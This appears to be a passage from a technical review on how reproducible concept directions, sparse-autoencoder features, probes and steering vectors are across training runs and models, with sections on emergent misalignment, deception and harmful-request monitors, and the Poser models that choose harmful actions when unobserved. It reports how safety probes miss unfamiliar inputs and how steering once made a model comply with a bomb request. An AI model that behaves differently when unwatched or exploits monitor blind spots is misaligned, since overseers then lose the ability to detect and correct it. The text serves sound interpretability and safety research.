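SAEs can share errors as well. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of SAEs on artificial data made from 512 known features in 256 dimensions. The more closely a feature matched one in the other SAE, the closer it usually was to a true feature (correlation 0.625). But each SAE also had a cluster of rarely active features, about 15 in some runs and 5 in others, that matched the other SAE well and resembled no true feature. Averaging the matched pairs would have preserved these features, and so would keeping whatever two runs agree on.

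### Why two large averages agree

A natural check on a mean direction is to repeat the whole procedure with new runs and see whether the second mean matches the first. If each run is an independent draw from the same population and two runs have an expected cosine of $\bar\rho$, then two separate means of $s$ runs have a cosine of about

$$\frac{s\bar\rho}{1+(s-1)\bar\rho}.$$

This approaches 1 as $s$ grows if $\bar\rho$ is positive. The formula holds even if the runs aren't copies of a single direction. Suppose every run gives either $a$ or a perpendicular direction $b$, with equal probability. The expected cosine between two runs is 0.5, so two means of 100 runs each will have a cosine of about 0.99. Both means lie close to the direction halfway between $a$ and $b$, which is 45 degrees from any direction a single run finds.

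Averages over many runs can agree closely even when single runs barely agree. If the expected cosine between single runs is 0.05, two means of 100 runs each still have a cosine of about 0.84. Close agreement between large averages therefore shows that the population of runs has a well-defined mean, but not that the method finds a single direction or that the mean would work as a concept direction. To interpret this agreement, readers need the number of runs in each average and the cosines between single runs.

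### Averaging steering vectors

Averaging can help even when there is no unique direction to find, if the alternatives have the same effect. Suppose several steering vectors have the form $v_0+n_i$, where the $n_i$ lie in the null space of the Jacobian $J$. Their mean has the same first-order effect on the output as each vector, because $J\bar v=Jv_0$. If the $n_i$ are random and centred on zero, they also gradually cancel as more vectors are averaged, and the mean approaches the shortest vector with this effect. The mean should then keep its own length, because stretching it to match the original vectors would strengthen its effect.

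A harder test of averaging uses the more than 800 perpendicular vectors that make a small chat model write code. Asked how to build a bomb, the model sometimes refused, sometimes wrote code and sometimes mixed refusal with code when steered with the average of the first two vectors. With the average of the first three, it complied in ordinary prose. With the average of the first 20, it refused, as it does without steering.

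The averages may have failed because they were too short. The average of $n$ perpendicular vectors of length $a$ has length $a/\sqrt n$, so averaging 20 vectors of length around 20 gives a vector of length about 4.5. Single code vectors had already stopped working when shortened to 7. When the averages were multiplied by $\sqrt n$ to restore the original length, the model wrote code again. Rescaling worked less reliably for two other behaviors. With rescaled averages of the vectors for answering like an alien species, the model answered in a similar style but mentioned bombs less. With rescaled averages of the vectors for producing science problems, it sometimes wrote a problem and sometimes complied with the harmful request.

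If only a vector's extent along one shared direction mattered, the plain average should work about as well as a typical single vector, because it would extend as far along that direction. It fails, so something else must contribute, such as a non-linear response to the vectors' other parts. The success of the rescaled average is only weak evidence for a shared direction, because multiplying the average of 20 vectors by $\sqrt{20}$ also makes its shared part about 4.5 times as large as a single vector's.

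A useful control would reverse ten of the 20 vectors before averaging and rescaling them. The result would have almost the same length, but the shared parts would mostly cancel. If the model still wrote code, a shared direction could not be the reason.

### Combining the outputs of sparse autoencoders

Averaging the weights of several SAEs would mix unrelated features, but their reconstructions can be averaged because they all estimate the same activation. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, averaged the reconstructions of eight SAEs that differed only in their starting weights, a method they call naive bagging. They prove that this is equivalent to using one large SAE that contains all the features of the eight, with every feature's strength divided by eight. Because the method doesn't average directions, a feature that all eight SAEs have learned appears eight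 times in the combined dictionary.

The expected squared error of such an average is

$$B+\frac{V}{s},$$

where $V$ is the variance between seeds and $B$ is the error that remains however many SAEs one averages. Gadgil and colleagues' results for one SAE and for eight are enough to estimate both terms:

| Language model | Error of one SAE | Error of eight averaged | Share of one SAE's error due to seed |
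|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 41.7 | 35.1 | 18% |
| Pythia-160M | 33.0 | 24.7 | 29% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 716.7 | 234.1 | 77% |

The shares differ greatly, but model size may not be the reason, because the three models also had different types of SAE. For Gemma, most of the error comes from the choice of seed, and averaging removes much of it. For GELU-1L, a single-layer language model, the eight SAEs mostly make the same errors.

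Gadgil and colleagues also report that bagging makes features more stable. For Gemma, the average cosine similarity between each feature and its best match in any of four other runs rose from 0.58 to 0.63. But each feature of a bagged dictionary is a feature of an ordinary SAE, so it is no more reproducible than before. The score can still rise because four bagged runs, with eight SAEs per run, provide 32 dictionaries in which to find a match, while four ordinary runs provide only four.

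A single SAE eight times as wide is a fairer comparison, since it offers as many candidates. It scored only 0.27, which fits other evidence that a smaller share of features is reproducible in wide dictionaries.

Duplicate features can also cause practical problems. In one test, Gadgil and colleagues tried to correct a classifier that had learned to use gender when predicting a person's profession from a biography. They switched off the 20 features most closely related to gender. On a scale where 1 means as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data, the bagged SAEs scored 0.021 for professors and nurses, and the wider SAE scored 0.047. They suggest that bagging did worse because more than 20 similar features carried the information about gender. With eight copies of each feature, switching off 20 might remove only two or three distinct ones.

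They also tried boosting, in which each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. This makes the SAEs less likely to learn the same features again, so it led to fewer duplicates and a higher score of 0.066. Boosting also gave better reconstructions than bagging in all three language models. But the later SAEs add detail rather than re-estimating the same features, so these results aren't evidence for averaging.

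### Building a dictionary from features that reappear

Another approach is to merge duplicate features and keep the ones that recur most often. Gerasimov and colleagues went through the features of several GPT-2 SAEs one at a time, adding each to a common pool only if its cosine similarity with every feature already there was below 0.7. They then estimated how often each pooled feature appeared across the SAEs, initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most frequent, and trained it on about 2 million more tokens.

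The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, and a modest number of source SAEs was enough for reproducible features to dominate it. An SAE built from the least frequent features did worse than one that started from random weights and trained on the same 2 million tokens. On standard tests, the SAE built from frequent features had mixed results:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Built from frequent features |
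|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

This method keeps the first version of each feature added to the pool instead of averaging the matching versions. Averaging them might give slightly better directions. If ten versions had cosines of 0.9 with one another, each would have a cosine of 0.95 with the shared direction, and their mean would have a cosine of 0.99. The gain would be small for the most reproducible features and larger for those near the threshold, where some of the matches may be wrong.

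Selection also can't fill a whole dictionary with highly reproducible features. Only about half of the 16,384 features in an ordinary run were stable, so the new SAE also had to include less stable ones, in one case some that reappeared in only about 30% of the runs. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that the method avoids a trade-off between stability and reconstruction only by using several SAEs, and that a single training run might not avoid it. Comparing two dictionaries built from separate sets of source SAEs would show how reproducible the whole procedure is.

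### Training runs to agree

Marks and colleagues went further and made agreement part of the training objective. They trained several SAEs at the same time with an extra penalty,

$$\alpha\,\big(1-\text{average best cosine between their features}\big),$$

averaged over all pairs of SAEs. They also restarted any SAE that had too many inactive features early in training. On the artificial data, this removed the cluster of shared false features, and the SAEs recovered more of the true ones. Much of the benefit may have come from the restarts, because the final reconstruction error with both changes differed by only 2.4% from the error with restarts alone.

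They then trained five SAEs on GPT-2 activations, each with a different number of active features. With 6 active features, the penalised SAE had a 17.5% lower reconstruction error than an ordinary one. (Marks and colleagues report 21%, because they divide by the new error instead of the old one.) The benefit shrank as the number of active features grew, and with 30 the error was 9% higher than without the penalty. In all five cases, GPT-2 predicted the next token better with the penalised reconstructions than with the ordinary ones, but still very poorly. The loss was between 9 and 11, compared with 3.1 for the unmodified model, probably because the SAEs had trained on only 2 million tokens.

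When SAEs are trained with a penalty for disagreement, their agreement is no longer evidence that the data determine their features, because two runs could satisfy the penalty by converging on the same arbitrary features. One could test for this by training two separate groups of SAEs, applying the penalty only within each group, and comparing features between the groups.

Retraining in cycles calls for similar caution. Each cycle inherits directions from the last, so a feature that persists is weaker evidence than one that independent runs discover separately. Jedryszek and Crook discuss a method by Martin-Linares and Ling that keeps the features with the most influence on next-token predictions after each cycle and passes their encoder directions unchanged to the next. Starting from a dictionary of about 65,000 features, the method found 197 that persisted. Jedryszek and Crook take this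 as a sign that standard dictionaries are highly redundant.

### What to keep instead of the mean

Several runs can also yield a subspace, a set of separate directions, or the most typical single run, meaning the one with the highest average cosine with the others. Which is best depends on how the runs differ. For ten runs, the options compare as follows:

| How the runs differ | Mean | Subspace | One mean per group | Most typical run |
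|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies, $\rho=0.25$ | Cosine of 0.88 with the shared direction | Up to ten dimensions, mostly noise | Same as the mean | Cosine of about 0.5 |
| Two perpendicular groups | 45° from both | The plane of the two directions | Both directions | One of the two |
| Spread round a plane | Short and arbitrary | The plane | Arbitrary | One valid direction among many |
| Same error in every run | Keeps the error | Keeps the error | Keeps the error | Keeps the error |

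If the runs are noisy copies of one direction, keeping all the dimensions they span doesn't estimate that direction any better than the mean does. In the model above, the mean is already the closest vector to $u$ in that subspace, and the other nine dimensions contain only noise. If two eigenvalues are large, the plane spanned by their eigenvectors keeps information that the mean would lose. But the eigenvectors shouldn't be read as concepts, because when the two eigenvalues are equal, any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane fits equally well. Grouping the runs by their cosines and averaging within each group recovers the two actual directions.

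The best choice also depends on the intended use. A subspace suits an experiment that removes a concept, because one can delete every direction in it. It is less convenient for steering, which requires choosing a direction and a sign. Keeping only the most typical run wastes most of the data if the runs are noisy copies of the same direction, but the result is always a direction that the method found, and one can test it unchanged.

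Zhao and colleagues keep a distribution of probe weights for each concept and draw new vectors from within one standard deviation of the mean. When they steered language models towards more joyful film reviews, these vectors worked better than a single probe or a difference of means. The distribution treats every coordinate as independent, so it can't represent a tilted plane or two separate groups. Training the probes on more descriptions would also narrow the distribution, and with it the supposed range of the concept, without any change in the language model.

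Before averaging several directions, it helps to check that they are compatible. Saadatinia and colleagues average SAE features from different layers and require that the features line up across those layers. When they dropped or reversed this requirement, the steered model's text became much less fluent for the most difficult behaviors. This is only indirect evidence about averaging over runs, because the features come from different layers, not different seeds.

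*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) replaces the single difference-of-means direction with a set of basis vectors. For a dataset of harmful requests, the vectors correspond to themes such as hacking, explosives, trafficking and misinformation. The set scored higher than the difference of means at extracting concepts in every combination of model and layer, and again with a second seed. The second seed gave broadly the same themes, but the number of vectors and how finely they divided each theme changed.

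## Do separately trained models share a direction?

Concept directions from two separately trained networks may also have a low cosine because the networks represent the same information in different coordinates. This problem applies to networks pretrained from different starting weights, but mostly not to fine-tuned copies of one model.

### The same network in other coordinates

Suppose a layer computes $Wh+b$ from an activation $h$, and let $A$ be any invertible matrix. Venkatesh and Kurapath show that replacing $h$ with $Ah$ and $W$ with $WA^{-1}$ changes nothing further on, because

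$$(WA^{-1})(Ah)+b=Wh+b.$$

A steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$ and has the same effect as before. For instance, if $A$ swaps the first two coordinates, the direction $(1,0)$ becomes $(0,1)$. The cosine between the two directions is 0, although the network behaves identically. Null-space ambiguity is different because it involves several vectors that have the same effect in one fixed network.

Probe weights change differently, because the score $w^\top h$ stays the same only if $w$ becomes $(A^{-1})^\top w$. Suppose a steering vector and a probe's weights are both $(1,1)$. If $A$ multiplies the second coordinate by 10, the steering vector becomes $(1,10)$ and the probe weights become $(1,0.1)$, which puts them 79 degrees apart. Only rotations and reflections, possibly with a uniform rescaling, preserve every cosine within a network. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation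 Spaces* (2026) therefore recommends relying on quantities that don't depend on the choice of coordinates.

In a transformer, every component that reads from or writes to the residual stream would need a matching adjustment, and the rescaling of activations between layers rules out most choices of $A$. Many rotations still work, and a random rotation reduces the cosine between corresponding directions to chance level.

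### Fine-tunes of one checkpoint

Fine-tuning continues training from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. It often uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Rotating the whole activation space would take coordinated changes in many layers without lowering the loss, so fine-tuning is unlikely to do it. Researchers can therefore compare directions from two fine-tunes of the same checkpoint without first converting them to a shared coordinate system.

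The main evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators in answer to unrelated questions. Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted misalignment directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, and intervening with one model's direction suppressed misalignment in others.

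Agreement depends on the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct with a wider range of datasets. Directions from models trained on bad advice or general chat were similar to one another, but their cosines with directions from models trained on code were low and sometimes negative. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced misalignment, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model increased it. Removing an unrelated direction should have made little difference.

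Directions can also agree because they were computed from the same texts. If several fine-tunes process the same aligned and misaligned answers, their activations will be similar because the models are similar, and so will the differences of means. The unmodified checkpoint might give nearly the same direction. It would be fairer to compare how each fine-tune has shifted the activations.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares the shifts in three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. After Nadaf removed a component common to all three, the shifts agreed at 0.90 on average, and at 0.84 to 0.94 in each of 24 layers. Random adapters of the same kind agreed at 0.11, a stricter baseline than the chance level of 0.014 for random vectors in the model's 5,120 dimensions.

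All three fine-tunes started from the same checkpoint, so their agreement may come from something the checkpoint already contained. To check, Nadaf ran the original model on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing a reckless writer and once after one describing a cautious writer. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics: medicine, finance, sports and code. The subspaces for two topics overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random subspaces.

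The overlap for code need not conflict with the low cosines above, because the two experiments measure different things. Nadaf's subspaces show how the original model represents a reckless writer when it reads code. A model fine-tuned on insecure code might become misaligned through a different mechanism, or its direction might partly capture the format of its answers.

Fine-tuned models may converge for reasons other than starting from the same model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with a range of learning-rate schedules. Among runs that fit the training data equally well, none was clearly better aligned than another. The runs may have reached the same solution or several equally misaligned ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether their directions would agree.

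Directions from fine-tunes of one checkpoint can be averaged directly. But averaging helps little when their cosine similarities are already around 0.9, and it doesn't remove any peculiarities they inherit from the checkpoint.

### Reading a behavior and writing it

An activation direction can reveal a behavior without revealing which weight changes produced it. Nadaf distinguishes a "read" channel, the activations in which the model expresses the behavior, from a "write" channel, the weight updates that install it. These are the effects of three interventions with the reckless-writer subspace:

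| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% of answers misaligned | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Block weight updates along the subspace | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% without blocking |
| Remove the subspace from activations after fine-tuning | 36% less misalignment | 1.6% more with a random subspace removed |

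The second intervention can fail even if no weight update writes to the blocked direction directly. Suppose fine-tuning cannot change what a layer writes along the first coordinate, but the next layer already copies the second coordinate into the first. Fine-tuning can then change the second coordinate, and the next layer copies that change into the first, so the activations still move along the blocked direction.

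Nadaf's first two interventions aren't perfectly matched, because the runs with blocked updates trained fewer of the model's weight matrices. The first intervention also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the training domain, so it may have removed the ability to play a reckless character rather than something specific to broad misalignment. Nadaf tested only one base model and didn't measure the overlap between the activation subspace and the weight directions that the three fine-tunes shared.

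In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether fine-tunes with similar directions also use the same components. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same kinds of advice. They then copied the outputs of attention heads, which move information between tokens, from a fine-tune into the original model one at a time, and measured how far each moved the activations towards the fine-tune's misalignment direction.

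Three heads were among the top five in all three models. With 368 candidates, three random sets of five would have 0.001 heads in common on average. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
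| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between fine-tunes, the donor's outputs restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The models seem to share some mechanisms, although these tests used only nine prompts, and the medical model wrote all the answers used to find the directions. The comparison also relies on the models' common checkpoint, because head numbers are arbitrary and wouldn't identify the same components across separately pretrained models.

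### Networks pretrained with different seeds

The MultiBERTs are 25 versions of the language model BERT that differ only in their pretraining seed. In *Subspace Chronicles* (2023), Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues trained linear probes on five of them for nine tasks, including parts of speech and sentiment. Each probe has one weight vector per class, and these vectors span a subspace. For the same task, the subspaces from different seeds were more than 80 degrees apart, although the probes performed about equally well.

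This is close to what unrelated subspaces would give. The principal angles between two random ten-dimensional subspaces of BERT's 768-dimensional space (the angles between their best-aligned directions, taken pair by pair) are typically about 83 degrees. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also trained new models from the same starting weights on slightly different data, and the angles between the original and new models' subspaces were only about 60 degrees. They conclude that starting weights affect what a model learns more than small differences in data. But the large angles between seeds could come from different coordinates alone, even if all the models had learned the same thing.

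PolyPythias is a newer set of models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seeds change both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that representations of linguistic information remain similar across seeds, because probes perform similarly and improve at the same stages of training. The paper measures angles only between probes from successive checkpoints of the same run, so these results don't show whether different seeds share directions.

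Some comparisons between models need no common coordinates. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measures an attention profile for each token of a text, and these profiles can be compared between models that read the same tokens. The profiles of Pythia models that differed only in their seed agreed at 0.82 on average, compared with 0.97 for base models and their instruction-tuned versions, though the seed comparison used longer texts. Probe scores can also be compared without common coordinates. Researchers could correlate or average the scores of truth probes from ten networks on the same statements, but they would have to run all ten networks.

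Models with similar internals can still behave differently on some concepts. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou et al., 2026) tested the ten PolyPythias models with 410 million parameters on two benchmarks of social stereotypes. On one benchmark, the overall score varied by only 3.9 percentage points between seeds, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. Part of this variation may be measurement noise, which is how van der Wal and colleagues explain the large variation in their own tests of gender bias. If the difference is real, a direction for such a stereotype could have different effects in two networks even after a perfect conversion between them.

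### Fitting a map between networks

To convert directions, researchers can run the same inputs through both networks and fit a matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\sum_i\|M h_i^A-h_i^B\|^2,$$

where $h_i^A$ and $h_i^B$ are the two activations for input $i$. A difference of means $v$ from network A then becomes $Mv$ in network B. Orthogonal Procrustes, a common variant, allows only rotations and reflections, so it preserves lengths and angles.

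A test of shared directions should leave the concept examples out when fitting $M$. If $M$ fits those examples exactly, it also maps their averages exactly, so

$$M(\mu_A^+-\mu_A^-)=\mu_B^+-\mu_B^-.$$

A matrix $M$ can be fitted to map one network's activations to the other's. If $M$ is unrestricted and fitted on the concept examples themselves, it can nearly always fit them exactly when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The directions would then agree perfectly whatever the networks had learned. Fitting $M$ on many unrelated texts and testing it on the concept examples avoids this problem. Repeating the fit with one network's inputs shuffled would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

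Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, fitted linear and non-linear maps between MultiBERTs models, using each model's average activation over a sentence. They found that early layers were more alike across seeds than later ones. For the non-linear maps, they used an invertible neural network. It recovered a known non-linear transformation far better than the linear methods did, but they had generated that transformation with a network of the same kind. Non-linear maps are also hard to use for concept directions, because they turn straight lines into curves, so the converted direction depends on the starting activation.

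*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) tested converted directions more directly, on models from different families. It used Procrustes maps to convert steering vectors from a labelled set of Gemma SAE features for use in several layers of a Llama model. The converted vectors kept much of the effect of vectors computed in Llama itself, whose effect seemed to be the upper limit. This is good evidence that some directions correspond across models, because those models differ in much more than their seed. But steering is a lenient test, because many different vectors can have the same effect.

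None of these studies computes directions for a concept such as truthfulness or refusal in several pretraining runs, fits a map between the networks, and then compares the directions. The probes of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues come closest, but they are compared without a map. Fitting maps would also allow averaging, since all the directions could first be converted into one network's coordinates. Unless the maps are rotations or reflections, the cosines and the weight of each direction in the average could depend on which network is the reference.

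### Comparing the arrangement of SAE features

Another approach compares how a whole set of features is arranged. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) first matched each feature in one model's SAE with the feature in another model's SAE whose activity correlated most strongly with it on the same tokens. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation or had no top keyword in common, and kept only one-to-one matches, which typically left about 20% of the pairs.

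They then compared the decoder vectors of these pairs with two scores. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all the features within each model and correlates the two lists. Rotating either model's space leaves these distances unchanged, so RSA needs no map between the spaces. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main dimensions of each set of vectors, finds linear combinations of them that correlate across the paired features, and averages those correlations.

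Lan and colleagues compared features from layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. SVCCA gave a similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random. RSA gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. The models share some structure, but the distances between features match only weakly. SVCCA can score higher because it allows the two spaces to be stretched as well as rotated.

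Groups of related features also tended to match. For 24 features about emotions in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, the SVCCA similarity score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling the pairs. For 21 features about countries in two Gemma models, the score was 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, and this difference could have been due to chance ($p=0.07$).

These scores cover only the roughly 20% of features that passed the filters. Even two SAEs trained on the same model disagree about many features, so some features may be unmatched because of differences between the SAEs rather than between the language models. Each score is also an average over the whole set, so a high score doesn't mean that any particular feature has the same direction in both models after conversion.

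## What can an overseer conclude from one direction?

An overseer of a deployed model works with one network, so only the variation between runs on that network matters. How much it matters depends on what the direction is for. A monitor scores activations to detect some kind of input or behavior, and its scores have to stay accurate on the inputs it will be used on. A steering intervention has to have a reliable effect with few side effects. A vector can be called the model's representation of deception only if it is identifiable, because very different vectors may work equally well for monitoring or steering, and they can't all be that representation.

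### Monitors and unfamiliar inputs

The AUROC (or AUC), a common measure of a detector's quality, is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behavior in AI agents, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe that detects falsification. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the agents' runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. If one run in 1,000 contained falsification and each run had only one turn, about one alarm in 36 would be real at the 2% setting. Longer runs would produce more false alarms.

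The probe read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations while GLM processed records of what another model, Gemini, had done. The probe can therefore be a useful monitor of Gemini without representing anything inside Gemini.

Two monitors can be interchangeable on familiar data and still disagree on unfamiliar inputs. For example, the scores of the earlier probes with weights $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ correlate at 0.83 when the two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1. If a new kind of input, such as a much longer document, adds 5 to the second coordinate, the first score rises by 15 and the second falls by 15. Each score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{109}\approx10.4$, so each moves by about 1.4 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed and both thresholds previously flagged 2% of harmless inputs, the first probe flags 27% of harmless inputs of the new kind and the second flags about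 0.02%.

Among the new inputs, the scores still correlate at 0.83, because adding a constant to a score doesn't change its correlations. The difference between the two scores does reveal the shift. This difference equals six times the second coordinate, so it has a standard deviation of 6 on familiar data, and the shift moves it by 30, or five standard deviations. Disagreement between probes can therefore indicate that an input is unfamiliar, but only if it is unfamiliar along an axis where their weights differ. If both probes had the weights $(1,3)$, they would make the same errors without disagreeing.

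Averaging the two probes gives $(1,0)$, which ignores the second coordinate. This helps if that coordinate has nothing to do with the concept, but the averaged probe will miss the new inputs if they express the concept along it.

Real probes can fail badly on new data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations from seven language models to tell malicious requests from harmless ones. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the training datasets, but recognised only 0% to 43% of the requests in two unseen malicious collections. The researchers also replaced the harmful content of some requests with something innocent, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on the original requests still flagged 63% to 92% of the innocent versions. When the researchers rephrased these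 versions, the classifiers labelled 83% to 100% of them harmless, so the classifiers had largely learned how malicious requests are worded.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites a less drastic result by Fomin. Classifiers of malicious inputs lost 8 to 16 points of AUC on datasets they weren't trained on, and dataset-specific features didn't explain the loss. The two findings may be compatible, because AUC measures only how requests are ranked. If unfamiliar malicious requests all score somewhat lower than familiar ones, a fixed threshold can miss nearly all of them even though most still rank above harmless requests.

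### How much the seed changes a safety probe

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. For each probe design, they tried 100 seeds for the starting weights and kept the probe that did best on validation data. They measured performance with a weighted average of error rates that gives the most weight to false alarms on everyday requests.

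Choosing the best of 100 seeds on validation data lowered this error on the test data by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003 across designs, compared with the median seed. The choice of design mattered far more. The median seed of a simple linear probe had an error of 0.064, compared with 0.025 for the best design. Some designs varied so much between seeds that the paper plots them separately. The chosen seed was often much worse than the seed that did best on the test data.

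These differences in overall error don't show whether probes trained with different seeds flag the same requests. Two probes that are each 95% accurate can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 10% of inputs. The better designs also combine several learned vectors, so they have no single concept direction to compare.

More seeds wouldn't fix a weakness in the design. The chosen linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% in very long prompts, which its training data didn't include. Probes of the same design trained with other seeds would probably have failed in the same way.

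*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which analyses 2,000 probes for deception, also finds that performance depends mostly on the researchers' choices. The design of the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, more than the training data or the layer did. Picking the best single probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception, with the results already known, improved it by 0.108. The gap suggests that "deception" may cover several things that need different detectors. If so, it is a mistake to search for one deception direction.

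### Rounding errors

Even a fixed probe can classify the same prompt differently from one run to another. Servers process requests in batches of varying size, often at lower numerical precision than was used to train the probe, and both slightly change the activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* measures the effect for 768 probes that detect sentiment or spam in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

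When the probes read the last token of the prompt, changing the batch size or precision altered 0.076% of verdicts, about one in 1,300. When they read the twentieth token of the model's answer, it altered 2.76%. Most of the increase occurred because rounding errors sometimes led the model to choose a different next token, so the probe read a different answer. When the two answers differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% when they matched.

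Accuracy at the twentieth token changed by only 0.31 percentage points because nearly as many verdicts became right as became wrong, so the paper recommends reporting agreement on individual examples. This makes equal sense for comparing seeds. Each probe in the study had only one training seed, so the results don't show whether rounding matters more or less than retraining. Safety monitors may be more sensitive than these probes because they have to make harder distinctions and more of their inputs may lie close to the threshold.

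### Steering in both directions

Steering doesn't require a unique vector either. Gemma-3 12B responded best of the models that Nguyen and colleagues steered to acknowledge hints in their reasoning. They built its vectors in four ways, and on one benchmark all four raised the acknowledgment rate by 24 to 28 percentage points. Side effects were modest, with accuracy falling by at most 7 points and looping or incoherent reasoning becoming 2 to 3 points more common on average. The same methods barely changed the acknowledgment rate of the smaller Gemma-3 4B.

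Nguyen and colleagues also found no relation between how well a probe could detect acknowledgment and how well steering could produce it. The evidence is weak because they compared only four kinds of hint in each model, but it is a reason not to assume that a good monitor will also steer well.

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. In several sets, steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on almost half of the inputs. Part of the variation came from the labels on the answers. A vector might work better when the desired answer was "A" than when it was "B", even though the training examples used both labels equally often. Recomputing the vector from another balanced sample would probably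 not remove this bias.

A stricter test is to subtract the vector as well as add it. Let $f(h)$ be the model's preference for a harmful choice when the activation is $h$. For a push of strength $\alpha$,

$$f(h\pm\alpha v)\approx f(h)\pm\alpha\,\nabla f^\top v+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,v^\top Hv,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. The middle term changes sign when the vector does, but the last term doesn't. If adding and subtracting $v$ both make the harmful choice more likely, the last term must outweigh the middle one. The vector then doesn't act as an axis with harmful behavior at one end and harmless behavior at the other. A strong push either way may simply disrupt whatever normally keeps the choice harmless.

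Clymer and colleagues (2024) built Poser, a collection of models, half of which choose harmful actions only when the prompt implies that nobody is watching. They computed a steering vector using only prompts on which the models behave well. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* recounts that adding this vector made the deceptive models choose harmful actions, but so did subtracting it. Someone who had only tested adding the vector would have concluded that it worked.

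The same work found a better vector for one of the deceptive models by gradient descent on a single prompt. Its best vector had these effects:

| Model's choice without steering | Changed by adding the vector | Changed by subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 93.4% | 1.1% |
| Harmful | 15.9% | 83.4% |

The vector largely controls the choice in both directions, but adding it turned a harmful choice into a harmless one in 15.9% of cases, when ideally it never would. It was also the best of several vectors, each trained on a different prompt, and their effects varied. In a separate experiment on refusals, the best of 24 such vectors worked on 96.9% of the test requests, but only three worked on more than 70%. When a method is this sensitive to the training example, an overseer can infer little from one successful vector about how well the next one will work.

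### When every run shares the same confound

Disagreement between runs is more conclusive than agreement for a claim about how a model represents a concept. If runs with plenty of data keep producing different directions, no single run can support the claim. Runs that agree may still share a confound, a property that accompanies the concept in the training examples.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Such probes usually learn from benchmark questions on one side and ordinary user requests on the other. Benchmark questions also look different, for instance because they have four answer options. Devbunova separated the two properties by having a language model rewrite user requests in benchmark format and by adding test prompts written as conversation. These are the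 shares of prompts that two probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as evaluation:

| Prompts | Correct label | Probe trained on the usual two groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
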